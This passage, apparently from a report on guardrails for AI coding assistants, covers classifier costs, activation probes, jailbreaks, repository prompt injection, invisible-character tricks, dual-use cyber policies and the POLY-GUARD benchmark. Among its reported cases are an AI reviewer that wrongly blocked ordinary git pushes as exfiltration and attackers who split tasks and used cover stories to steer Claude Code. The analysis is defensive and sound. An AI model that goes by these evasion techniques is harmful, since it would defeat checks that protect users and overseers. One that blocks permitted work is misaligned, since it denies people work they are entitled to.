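| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Checking the prompt and answer together cut the rate of serious weaknesses roughly in half but took 50% more compute. Later systems made up for this by running the compute-heavy classifier less often. In the final version, a linear probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the first version of these safeguards.

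The counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the last three systems reliably. The refusal rate is based on much more data, a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 0.05%, the shop would see one refusal every two months from its 1,000 monthly requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the older design in the table had already reached 0.073%, so most of the drop apparently came from improvements other than the change of design.

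These classifiers screened for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which programmers seldom mention. Harmful cyber requests are much closer to programmers' everyday work. Kramár and colleagues point out that these requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. A cyber classifier could therefore refuse far more than 0.05% of a programmer's requests.

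Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse, and therefore less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but it got 32% and 49% under two of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried. The difference between those two results suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them.

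### Classifiers that use the model's internal states

An activation classifier is a more direct way to close the capability gap, because it may be able to use what the model has already decoded. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

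OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of the three models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they work while the model is writing:

1. The classifier monitors the model's activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is about to appear.
2. If it finds one, the system pauses the text going to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content really is harmful.
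4. The system then blocks the answer or lets the text continue.

A false alarm at the first step therefore causes a short delay, unless the separate check makes the same mistake. OpenAI has to train and tune a classifier for each model, because the patterns differ between models. Only companies with access to a model's internal states can add this kind of classifier.

Harmful requests are also harder to detect in long code. If a classifier averages its scores over a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token harmful request barely changes the result. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks placed among long code. The probe they chose for further work averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, and it missed 3%.

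Using the highest score risks false alarms instead, because a million tokens give a probe many chances to raise one. One version that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long coding prompts, compared with 1.2% for the chosen probe.

A probe can also miss harmful requests that the model can interpret. Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests as stories, and kept only those that still drew harmful answers. The chosen probe missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary classifier, missed 21%. The probe had been trained on more direct requests, which may be why it missed the same aims in an unfamiliar form. On a set of existing jailbreaks, the probe did better, missing 2% while Flash missed 9%. Each method can catch requests that the other misses, which is a good reason to use both.

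GPT-5.6's safeguards also had weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests without being redesigned for each. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the classifiers' labels as they appeared and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

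Some of these attacks barely reduce the model's ability. With OpenAI's blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after further fixes it solved none. Safeguards outside the model were therefore effective against this attack once OpenAI knew about it, but they offer less assurance against attacks that nobody has found yet.

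OpenAI also strengthened refusal training for its next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, which should make it harder to request a forbidden program in harmless pieces.

### Instructions planted in a repository

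In the attacks described so far, the user is trying to get around the guardrail. In prompt injection, someone else plants the instructions, and the user is usually a victim.

A repository, the collection of files that make up a software project, is a convenient place to hide instructions for an AI agent. *Beyond the Payload*, an August 2026 benchmark of coding agents, puts the injected text in files the agent will open during a routine task, such as a configuration file when it sets up a project or a test file when it works on tests. A user can fall victim just by asking for either task.

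Repositories also contain many legitimate instructions. A README lists the commands that install the software, and some projects have a rules file written for AI assistants. Flagging every instruction would flag most projects, so a guardrail has to judge whether each instruction fits the user's request. This is difficult because a command that downloads a useful component can look much like one that downloads malware.

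Training has made models more resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI tests its models on attacks hidden in the results that tools return. On attacks through search and function calls, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. On attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, Sol had a perfect score. However, these tests use attacks that OpenAI already knows. A coding assistant may also open hundreds of files in a day, so even a low failure rate matters.

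A developer can also write security rules into the assistant's standing instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites research in which such rules reduced but did not eliminate attacks. It also cites a system that turns a project's written rules into automated checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the model received the same rules only in its prompt. These results support enforcing rules outside the model where possible, though someone must first write each rule precisely enough for a program to check.

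Planted text can also disrupt the AI tools that inspect suspicious files. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes malware, found by the security company ESET in 2026, that contains a comment meant to make an AI scanner refuse to finish its analysis. A security team can guard against this by treating a refusal as an unfinished check and passing the file to a person or another tool. This takes extra time but keeps the file from going through unexamined.

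### Code that looks different from what runs

*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, showed that the code a reviewer sees on screen can differ from the code the computer runs. This difference comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode includes invisible characters that change the direction in which text appears. With one of them, the stored letters "abc" can appear on screen as "cba".

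Editors follow these characters when they display a file, but compilers process the text in its stored order. Most languages reject them in working code but accept them in comments and quoted text. An attacker can use them there to rearrange what a reviewer sees, so that a comment looks like working code or the reverse. Boucher and Anderson demonstrated this in 12 languages, including Python and Java, with small programs that print a message when run, although the displayed code appears to print nothing.

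Boucher and Anderson began warning software suppliers privately in July 2021, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021) made the problem public on November 1. Nine of the 19 suppliers they contacted promised a fix. GitHub now displays a warning, and GitLab, Bitbucket and the editor Visual Studio Code make the hidden characters visible. Rust's compiler reports an error, and the GCC compiler gives a warning. The Java team declined to change the language and said code editors should address the problem.

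Software can find these characters far more easily than it can predict a program's behavior, because each one has a fixed number. Telling attacks from accidents is harder. GitHub searched more than a billion saved code changes for suspicious uses and found 7,444, but 98.8% were false positives, many of them probably from tools that insert the characters carelessly. Still, the search flagged fewer than one change in 100,000, so few developers would have seen a false alarm.

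Banning the characters would make it harder to write comments in Hebrew or Arabic, and it wouldn't solve the whole problem. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives the example of a loop that seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. The file contains no invisible characters, but it stores those two letters in the opposite order, so the loop does nothing. The standard recommends that editors arrange text according to the code's structure, and it recommends tools that remove unnecessary direction characters and insert the correct ones.

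The same trick can affect a coding assistant that asks for permission before it runs a command. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that the user may approve a command that differs from the one shown on the screen. The user's approval is often the last safeguard after the automated checks, so the approval window needs to show hidden characters too.

Other invisible characters can carry messages that the model can read but the user can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models on instructions hidden this way and collected 8,308 answers. Models followed the instructions far more often when they had tools, and which encodings worked depended on the company that made the model. A guardrail tested with one company's model may therefore miss messages that another company's model can read.

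*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the original file and a copy with invisible characters removed, and raising an alert if they differ. It also recommends that the classifier and the model process unusual characters in the same way, so that both receive the same text. The comparison takes little computation, but it will sometimes flag harmless text, because Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart and some emoji use another to join several symbols. A guardrail can reduce these false alarms by applying the strictest rules only to code and commands, where invisible characters are rarer, but it still has to allow them in the text that a program displays to its users.

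## When the same program can serve defence or attack

Even after a guardrail has removed every invisible character, decoded every string and worked out exactly what a program will do, it may not have enough information to decide whether to allow the program. For example, an owner could use a script to back up all the files in an office to a distant server, and an intruder could use an identical script to steal them.

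Security professionals call a program dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Such programs are hard to screen for a reason separate from Rice's theorem, which limits what a guardrail can find out about a program's behaviour. The guardrail also lacks facts about the people involved, such as who owns the data a program copies and who agreed to the copying.

### Programs that share most of their code

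Backup software and data-stealing malware both go through a computer's folders, choose files, compress them and send copies to another machine. Both are usually designed to run on a schedule without slowing the computer down. They differ in who owns the files and who controls the machine that receives them. The program must contain that machine's address or a way to look it up, so a guardrail can sometimes find out where the copies go, but the address doesn't reveal who rents the machine.

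Disk encryption and ransomware both use a key to make readable files unreadable, often with the same published algorithm. They differ in whether the owner agreed and who holds the key afterward, which the rest of the code can help reveal. An encryption product shows the owner a recovery key or stores one with the employer's IT department. Ransomware has to keep the key from the owner, because the criminal plans to sell it back. The criminal also has to tell the victim how to pay, usually in a plain-English ransom note that a simple filter can recognize. But the note may be in a separate file, and someone who asks an assistant only for the encryption function may never mention it.

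Remote-support software lets a technician see a customer's screen, move the mouse and open files. Spyware gives the same powers to someone the victim doesn't know about. The difference is consent, which sometimes leaves traces in the code, because a support tool normally asks for permission and displays a notice while the technician is connected. Code that hides the notice is suspicious, but some employers run hidden monitoring on laptops they own, which is legal in some countries and not in others. A consent screen is also weak evidence, because a jealous partner can pick up someone's phone and tap "Allow". An ordinary support program then becomes stalkerware, software for secretly tracking a person.

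A guardrail can treat a hidden notice or a withheld key as suspicious, but it mostly has to rely on what the user says about ownership and consent.

### Where two companies draw the line

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should tell apart. It has four categories:

- Prohibited use helps attackers much more than defenders. It includes developing malware, disabling security software and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
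- High-risk dual use is dangerous in the wrong hands but part of a security professional's normal work. Examples are breaking into a client's network to test it and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual use more often helps defenders. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block.
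- Benign use includes secure coding, debugging, installing security updates and investigating break-ins. If the classifiers block any of it, they have probably made a mistake.

Anthropic bases these categories on an activity's harms and benefits across everyone who might ask for it. It prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including ways of avoiding detection, because these techniques can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks. A blocked request therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic thinks the user is a criminal.

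OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with a model built for coding, sorts cybersecurity uses into three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploits, large-scale scanning and searches by AI agents for flaws, as long as nobody steals data or causes damage. Harmful actions are unauthorized or destructive acts against someone else's systems, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware.

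OpenAI's definition of a harmful action depends on who owns the system and whether they gave permission. This captures what makes an attack wrong, but a classifier often lacks that information. Anthropic's prohibited list mostly names activities, so a classifier can apply it more easily from the text alone, but it also blocks some people who have permission.

The two companies also place some of the same work differently:

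| Task | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating malware for use against others | Prohibited | Harmful action |
| Taking malware apart to learn how it works | Benign | Supported for verified users |
| Testing whether an attack avoids detection | Prohibited | Supported for verified users |
| Breaking into a client's network to test it | High-risk dual use, blocked | Supported for verified users |

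The verified users belong to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which places fewer restrictions on people who have proved their identity and purpose. Other logged-in users could also get help with high-risk work by default, but OpenAI monitored them and required frequent users to verify their identity. The table compares different models at different times, and both companies expected to revise their rules. Still, it shows that two companies with similar aims can disagree about whether a malware analyst is doing routine work. OpenAI also notes that experts using the same categories sometimes disagree about borderline cases.

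#### Debugging malware and taking it apart

Anthropic allows malware reverse engineering but prohibits malware debugging, and both can begin with the same question. Suppose an analyst receives a suspicious program from a customer and runs it in an isolated laboratory, where it crashes. The analyst pastes the code into an assistant and asks why. The program's author could send an identical request after seeing the same crash.

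A guardrail could distinguish the analyst from the program's author by looking at the answer. The analyst mainly needs an explanation of what the program does, while a repaired copy is more useful to the author. An exchange classifier could allow the explanation and block the repair. This would be a sensible compromise, but it would sometimes fail, because a skilled author may need only the explanation and an analyst sometimes has to get the program running to observe it.

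#### Permission that the user describes

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner pays for, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester's contract specifies which systems may be attacked and on which dates. OpenAI prohibits even dual-use work that goes "in excess of granted authorization", so a command that was acceptable during the contract could be forbidden the day after it ends.

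The tester can paste the contract into the prompt, but an attacker can paste a forged one. A classifier can check whether the details are consistent, such as whether the contract names the server in the command. Someone has to contact the client or verify the tester to find out whether the contract is real. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 makes this check unnecessary by blocking the work for everyone, which is simple and fairly safe but also blocks every honest tester.

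#### Flaws that other tools can find

Anthropic's limits on vulnerability research depend on which flaws other models can find, rather than on who the user is. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to fix those. Its classifiers should block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks can rate essentially the same model output differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a popular Java component that became public in December 2021. The scale would have rated a jailbreak as severe if it had let a model find the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could. A jailbreak that does the same today gets the lowest rating because every scanner already detects the flaw.

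This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but it is awkward for a classifier to apply. Its training examples reflect what other models could do when the examples were labeled, and other models keep improving. The rule therefore needs regular updates even if the classifier interprets every request correctly.

### Exfiltration and where the data goes

Exfiltration means moving data out of its owner's control without permission. The categories above mostly concern whether the user is an attacker. With a coding assistant, the user can also be the victim, because the assistant has access to private files and may send them elsewhere by mistake or in response to a prompt injection.

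Sometimes the developer sends the assistant a secret. Suppose the shop's report can't connect to the database, and the developer pastes in the settings file, which contains the database password, and asks what is wrong. Many cloud services issue access keys in a recognizable format, so a simple pattern search can find those, but it will probably miss a password based on a street name.

If the guardrail runs on the AI company's servers, the password has already left the shop by the time the guardrail detects it. A check on the developer's own computer can stop the message before it is sent. If the shop has a contract that allows it to send source code to the AI company, pasting the rest of the file is fine and only the password is a problem.

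Generated code is also hard to screen because it may send data out long after it is written. Suppose the developer asks for a function that emails the monthly report to the shop's accountant. A well-written function reads the accountant's address from a settings file, so that nobody has to edit the program when the accountant changes. An output classifier that examines the function can therefore detect that it sends customer data to some address, but not whose address it is. The program may first run next month, when neither the assistant nor its guardrail is involved.

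Much ordinary software sends data out in this way. An online shop sends card details to a payment company and crash reports to whoever maintains the software. A classifier that blocked all such code would be useless to web developers. A more useful one could show the developer which data the program sends and where it gets the destination address, and leave the decision to someone who knows the business.

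When the assistant itself runs a command, a guardrail can check the destination at that moment. Anthropic defines prohibited exfiltration as moving stolen data from the owner's devices to devices outside the owner's control, either directly or through a well-known service such as a cloud provider. A list of reputable websites wouldn't distinguish the shop's backup from a thief's copy, because both could go to the same web address at the same cloud company and differ only in whose account receives them.

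Looking at the command alone works even less well. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, kept asking for approval, a sizable minority of the company's staff wrote a rule that approved every command beginning with "python". Such a rule allows both a program that counts customers and one that uploads the customer list, since both commands can begin the same way.

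According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the network policy for the company's own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A rule based on destination is easier to enforce than one based on intent, but it can't distinguish between two accounts on a permitted site.

### When an ordinary upload looked like theft

Git is the tool that most programmers use to keep track of changes to their code. At the end of a task, the shop's developer might run this command:

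```
git push origin main
```

The command `git push origin main` uploads the latest changes to another copy of the repository, usually on a service such as GitHub. "Main" is the version of the code to send, and "origin" is a nickname for the receiving repository, whose full address Git stores in the project's settings. The command therefore sends private files to an outside company's computers without naming the company, and programmers all over the world run it every day.

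In July 2026 a new version of Codex reportedly mistook such uploads for theft. Codex normally works inside a sandbox with no internet access and needs approval for any action that reaches outside it. In April OpenAI had introduced Auto-review, in which a second AI agent decides on these requests instead of the user. The reviewer follows a written policy, and OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists "sending private data, secrets, or credentials to untrusted destinations" among the actions it should block.

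*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about Codex, reports that version 0.144.0, released on July 9, gave the reviewer new instructions meant to make it better at recognizing dangerous actions. According to the post, the reviewer then classified normal pushes to private repositories as exfiltration, the publishing of software packages as an attack on the software supply chain, and scripts that replace old passwords as attempts to steal them. The post adds that OpenAI restored the previous policy in version 0.144.2, released on July 13.

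The post is the only source for the detail about git push. OpenAI's release note, as quoted in the post, says the company rolled back a "prompting regression", meaning a change to the instructions that had made the reviewer worse. The note doesn't mention pushes or exfiltration, and the post doesn't say how many developers the error affected.

The reported mistake is easy to understand, though. A push to an outside server fits a literal description of exfiltration, since private data leaves the computer. It no longer fits when the destination is the company's own private repository, which is about as trusted as a destination can be. But if git push were always allowed, an assistant could use an equally ordinary-looking command to upload the shop's code to a public repository or a stranger's.

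To judge a push properly, a reviewer has to find the address behind the nickname and work out whether the user trusts it. OpenAI gives the Codex reviewer the user's messages, the assistant's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything, although it rarely does. A company can replace part of the policy with its own text, so the shop could list the repositories it owns.

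Unlike Codex's reviewer, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive the text that tools return. That text can help Codex's reviewer recognize a safe push, for example when an earlier command's output includes the repository's address. But it can also contain planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands the user hadn't authorized.

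Trębacz and colleagues also designed the reviewer to approve actions the user has explicitly asked for, even if they would seem risky without that request. "Push my changes when the tests pass" is good evidence that the shop's developer wants the upload. If the reviewer still refuses, the developer can approve one retry of that action. The reviewer considers this approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

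In OpenAI's earlier measurements, the reviewer seldom blocked Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. These figures predate the July release, so they show how the reviewer behaved under a policy that worked.

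Trębacz and colleagues also tested whether the reviewer caught dangerous actions. It refused 99.3% of invented prompt-injection cases in which planted text tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files. It refused 90.3% of cases in which an overeager assistant went too far on its own, for example by sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended. The overeager cases may be harder because the assistant is pursuing the user's real goal, whereas a planted instruction usually conflicts with that goal in a way the reviewer can notice.

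OpenAI wrote or adapted these test cases because dangerous actions are rare in its ordinary work. They can't measure how many real leaks the reviewer would stop. The reviewer examines only actions that need to cross the sandbox's boundary. If a company has already allowed access to a website, an upload to that site may go through without review.

The blog post correctly argues that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions for such a reviewer will only improve it, since a change in wording can affect decisions nobody thought to test. But pushing code is among the most common things a programmer does, so a test set with a few dozen ordinary pushes would probably have revealed this error before the release.

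### Dividing a project into harmless requests

Each decision so far concerned one program or command. A user can also request a forbidden program in pieces, as Glukhov and colleagues show with "mosaic prompts". With a coding assistant, each piece can be an action, so a user can have a whole project carried out this way.

Someone who wants a script that copies an office's files could ask separately for functions that list the files in a folder, compress them and upload them to a given address. Programmers routinely ask for all of these.

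Examining the requests together is of limited help, because a guardrail that combined them correctly would find a backup program and would still have to determine who owns the files. Combining requests helps more when the result includes something a legitimate project wouldn't need, such as a ransom note or a list of other people's passwords.

An attacker might divide a complex campaign into many small steps and get help with each one, without ever asking for anything OpenAI would class above low-risk dual use. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as an "under-studied" remaining risk of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded that it could assess the most serious cyber risks better by looking at whole operations than at single actions, but its classifiers still have to label individual prompts and answers.

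OpenAI responds by keeping a record for each account that adds up signs of risk over time. Specialists review the most worrying cases, and the company can then warn users, restrict what they can do or ban them. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product, so OpenAI lets that company attach an identifier for each user to requests. Otherwise one attacker's requests would be mixed up with those of thousands of innocent customers.

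Account records also have limits. OpenAI acknowledges that its controls could fail to stop banned users from returning under new identities, and that false alarms add to reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of real attackers. Someone can also spread a project across several companies' models, or run part of it on a downloadable model, so that no single company sees all the requests.

Some projects can't be split entirely into harmless requests. An attack with several stages may need forbidden help at more than one of them, and an attacker whose jailbreak works only once must do the rest themselves. This is one reason Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on many kinds of task.

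In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent without the wider context, and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test.

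Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in September and banned the accounts it identified.

The attackers used their cover story in place of a penetration tester's contract, claiming to have the permission that separates an authorized test from a crime. Each task looked acceptable partly because that claim was plausible. The case supports monitoring accounts as well as individual messages, although monitoring didn't stop the group before it had entered some networks.

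### Criminals who use coding assistants

Criminals with fewer resources than a government have also used these tools. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The thief threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The harmful step was copying files, which backup software also does routinely. The thief didn't use ransomware, so a guardrail that looked only for programs that encrypt a victim's files would have missed the scheme.

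In the same report, Anthropic described someone who had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without the model. Helping someone write code they apparently couldn't write alone is a more serious guardrail failure than saving an expert time on a familiar function, even if the code is nothing new.

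These cases show that criminals have obtained useful help despite refusal training and classifiers, but not how often this happens. An AI company can report only the misuse it finds on its own service, and the people it misses may be more careful than those it catches.

Malware analysts could in principle count the AI-written programs among those they collect, but they often can't tell who or what wrote a program. Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security. In that job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI, but mentioned VoidLink as an example, which the security company Check Point had disclosed.

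Kaye comes across malicious scripts that seem partly written by a model. They have a neat comment above each function, sometimes with emojis, and malware authors don't usually write such comments. Compilers discard comments, so an analyst who has only the compiled program may have to rely on its status messages, which in AI-written code tend to be uniform and in good English.

A guardrail can't use these features to recognize malware, because they are also common in legitimate code. A coding assistant would probably put the same tidy comments in the shop's monthly report. Kaye told Zorz that malware also still contains example code from the internet, with placeholder names that nobody changed. It is hard to tell whether the author copied that code by hand or a model supplied it.

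Kaye's team investigates advertising fraud, in which criminals often use mobile apps and simple game websites to collect money from advertisers. The clearest change Kaye described was in the number of apps, from tens in a typical campaign to hundreds now. The newer apps look mass-produced and appear much faster. The code of a simple game may contain nothing a malware classifier should flag. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover this kind of fraud unless it involves malware or some other cyberattack, though the company uses separate classifiers for some activities outside their scope.

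## How accurately classifiers judge code

Researchers have measured how often guardrails catch harmful requests for code and how often they flag harmless ones. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails on a large set of prepared examples. Fourteen of them caught more than half of the requests for malware, but none caught half of the ordinary-looking requests that lead to insecure code.

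### How the POLY-GUARD test works

POLY-GUARD contains more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and code generation. The 1,790 code examples concern either insecure or biased code.

For insecure code, Kang and colleagues took 35 kinds of mistake from two widely used lists, the CWE Top 25 software weaknesses and the OWASP Top 10 web application risks. For each kind, a language model wrote functions containing the mistake, in C, C++, Python or Java, and plain-English requests meant to lead another assistant to write the same functions. The researchers told the model to hide the mistake and to keep words such as "unsafe" and "malicious" out of the requests.

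The shop's developer might type a similar request: "Write a function called find_orders that takes a customer's name from the web form and returns that customer's orders." An assistant could answer with a safe function, or with one that pastes the name unaltered into a database query. POLY-GUARD would label the request unsafe if it were paired with the second function. A guardrail that receives only the request therefore has to predict whether the answer will contain that mistake.

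For biased code, the researchers combined 12 settings, such as hiring and credit, with 17 characteristics, such as age, religion and income. For example, a program might lower a job applicant's score because of their age.

About half of the examples are harmless. Kang and colleagues generally made these by having a model change an unsafe example as little as possible while making its purpose acceptable. The harmless examples therefore resemble the harmful ones much more than a developer's everyday requests do, so a guardrail will probably raise more false alarms on them than it would in ordinary use.

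### Recall beside the false positive rate

Kang and colleagues ran each guardrail with its default settings, first on the request alone and then on the request together with the model's answer. Here are the results on insecure code for Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers, and for Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial filters:

| Guardrail | Recall, request only | False positive rate, request only | Recall, with answer | False positive rate, with answer |
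|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 21.8% | 1.9% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45.8% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 65.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.5% | 4.9% | 56.4% | 28.3% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 31.3% | 27.5% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

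Recall means little here without the false positive rate. The small version of Llama Guard 3 has the highest recall in the first column, but it flagged harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. Bedrock was only slightly better. Llama Guard 4 caught about as many harmful requests as Bedrock, with less than a fifth of the false alarms. Newer versions weren't always better, since the larger Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer harmful requests than Llama Guard 2.

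Some guardrails not shown in the table did better. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian caught 43.3% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 6.5%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used here as a guardrail, caught 30.8% with a false positive rate of 0.8%.

Adding the answer to the classifiers' input had mixed results, even though the answer contained the insecure code. Bedrock more than doubled its recall but also flagged 60% of the harmless conversations. Llama Guard 4's recall rose by 26 percentage points and its false positive rate by 23, so most of the change came from flagging more conversations of all kinds. Granite Guardian's recall fell by half.

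Kang and colleagues describe the effect of context more favorably. They report that 12 of the 14 guardrails they compared on code did better with the whole conversation. Their measure is F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can make a guardrail that flags too much look better than it is. On a test set that is half harmful, flagging every example gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. None of the 19 guardrails scored that high on insecure code, whether or not they were given the answer. The highest score was 0.62, from Bedrock with the answer.

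Context helped much more with requests to exploit known security flaws, which belong to POLY-GUARD's separate cybersecurity field. The smaller Granite Guardian flagged 70.4% of the harmless requests when it saw them alone, but 0.5% when it also saw the answers, and its recall rose from 91.5% to 98.0%. The answer probably makes it much clearer whether the user is getting an explanation or an attack. But WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged more of the harmless requests when it also saw the answers.

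### Words that name the harm

WildGuard caught 88.1% of the requests for biased code but only 11.4% of the requests for insecure code. A request for biased code has to mention people and usually mentions a characteristic such as age or religion, while a request for insecure code may mention only forms, files and database tables. The difference suggests that WildGuard relies largely on words, which is how most guardrails learned to screen ordinary prose. Reliance on words doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama Guard 4 caught only 9.7% of the requests for biased code and Azure caught 0.4%.

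The results for malware support the same reading. When screening requests alone, Bedrock caught 73.8% of those for malware, with a false positive rate of 6.9%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 63.1%, with a rate of 0.6%. These requests name the kind of malicious program, such as ransomware or spyware. Malicious code doesn't have to include such a label, as the disguised worms showed, so these scores are better evidence of how well the classifiers recognize requests for malware than of how well they recognize malware itself.

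Kang and colleagues also added misleading text to harmful examples that five of the stronger guardrails had all caught before. The added text got 61.5% of the insecure code examples past WildGuard and all of them past the larger Granite Guardian. The results for all five guardrails are multiples of one-thirteenth, so there may have been as few as 13 such examples. The five guardrails agreed on very little insecure code even without the misleading text.

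A product can score low on insecure code and still work as intended. Azure Content Safety mainly screens for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a careless database query fits none of these categories. Meta has CodeShield for insecure code. Most of the requests in this part of the test also shouldn't be blocked, so it is arguably correct for an input classifier to allow the find_orders request.

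Amazon added code support to Bedrock's guardrails five months after the test, so Bedrock's scores in the table may be out of date. But AWS's examples give no reason to expect much better scores on insecure code. None of them contains a program with a security mistake, and AWS gives no accuracy figures with them. In one example, a company has banned the topic of red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. The guardrail then blocks a request for help with a mock settings panel that returns only a placeholder, apparently because the request mentions adversarial attacks.

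### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built a monitor that screens for dangerous cyber work and not for careless programming. It has two stages:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a prompt or an answer has anything to do with cybersecurity. If not, the check ends there.
2. A slower model reasons about whatever the first stage passes on. It decides which of OpenAI's categories the material belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may receive it.

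The second stage should stop harmful actions and high-risk dual use. OpenAI also uses the results to send some risky requests to a less capable model and to update its account records.

OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity material in a sample that resembled its normal traffic. Anything it misses never reaches the reasoning model in the second stage. The harmful share of the missed material is hard to guess. A request for an obvious attack is probably easier to recognize as cybersecurity than a question about a password form, but an attack disguised as ordinary programming may also get past the first stage.

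To test the reasoning model, OpenAI collected deliberately difficult examples. Some were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labeled every example by hand. The results were:

| Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

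For every 100 prompts it should have stopped, the monitor caught about 78 and wrongly flagged about 130 others. For every 100 answers it should have stopped, it caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others. OpenAI deliberately accepted that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work so that it would catch more dangerous work.

These figures don't describe everyday traffic. Most everyday requests are much easier to judge than the test examples, which should raise precision, but harmful requests are also much rarer, which lowers it. OpenAI published no figures showing which effect is larger.

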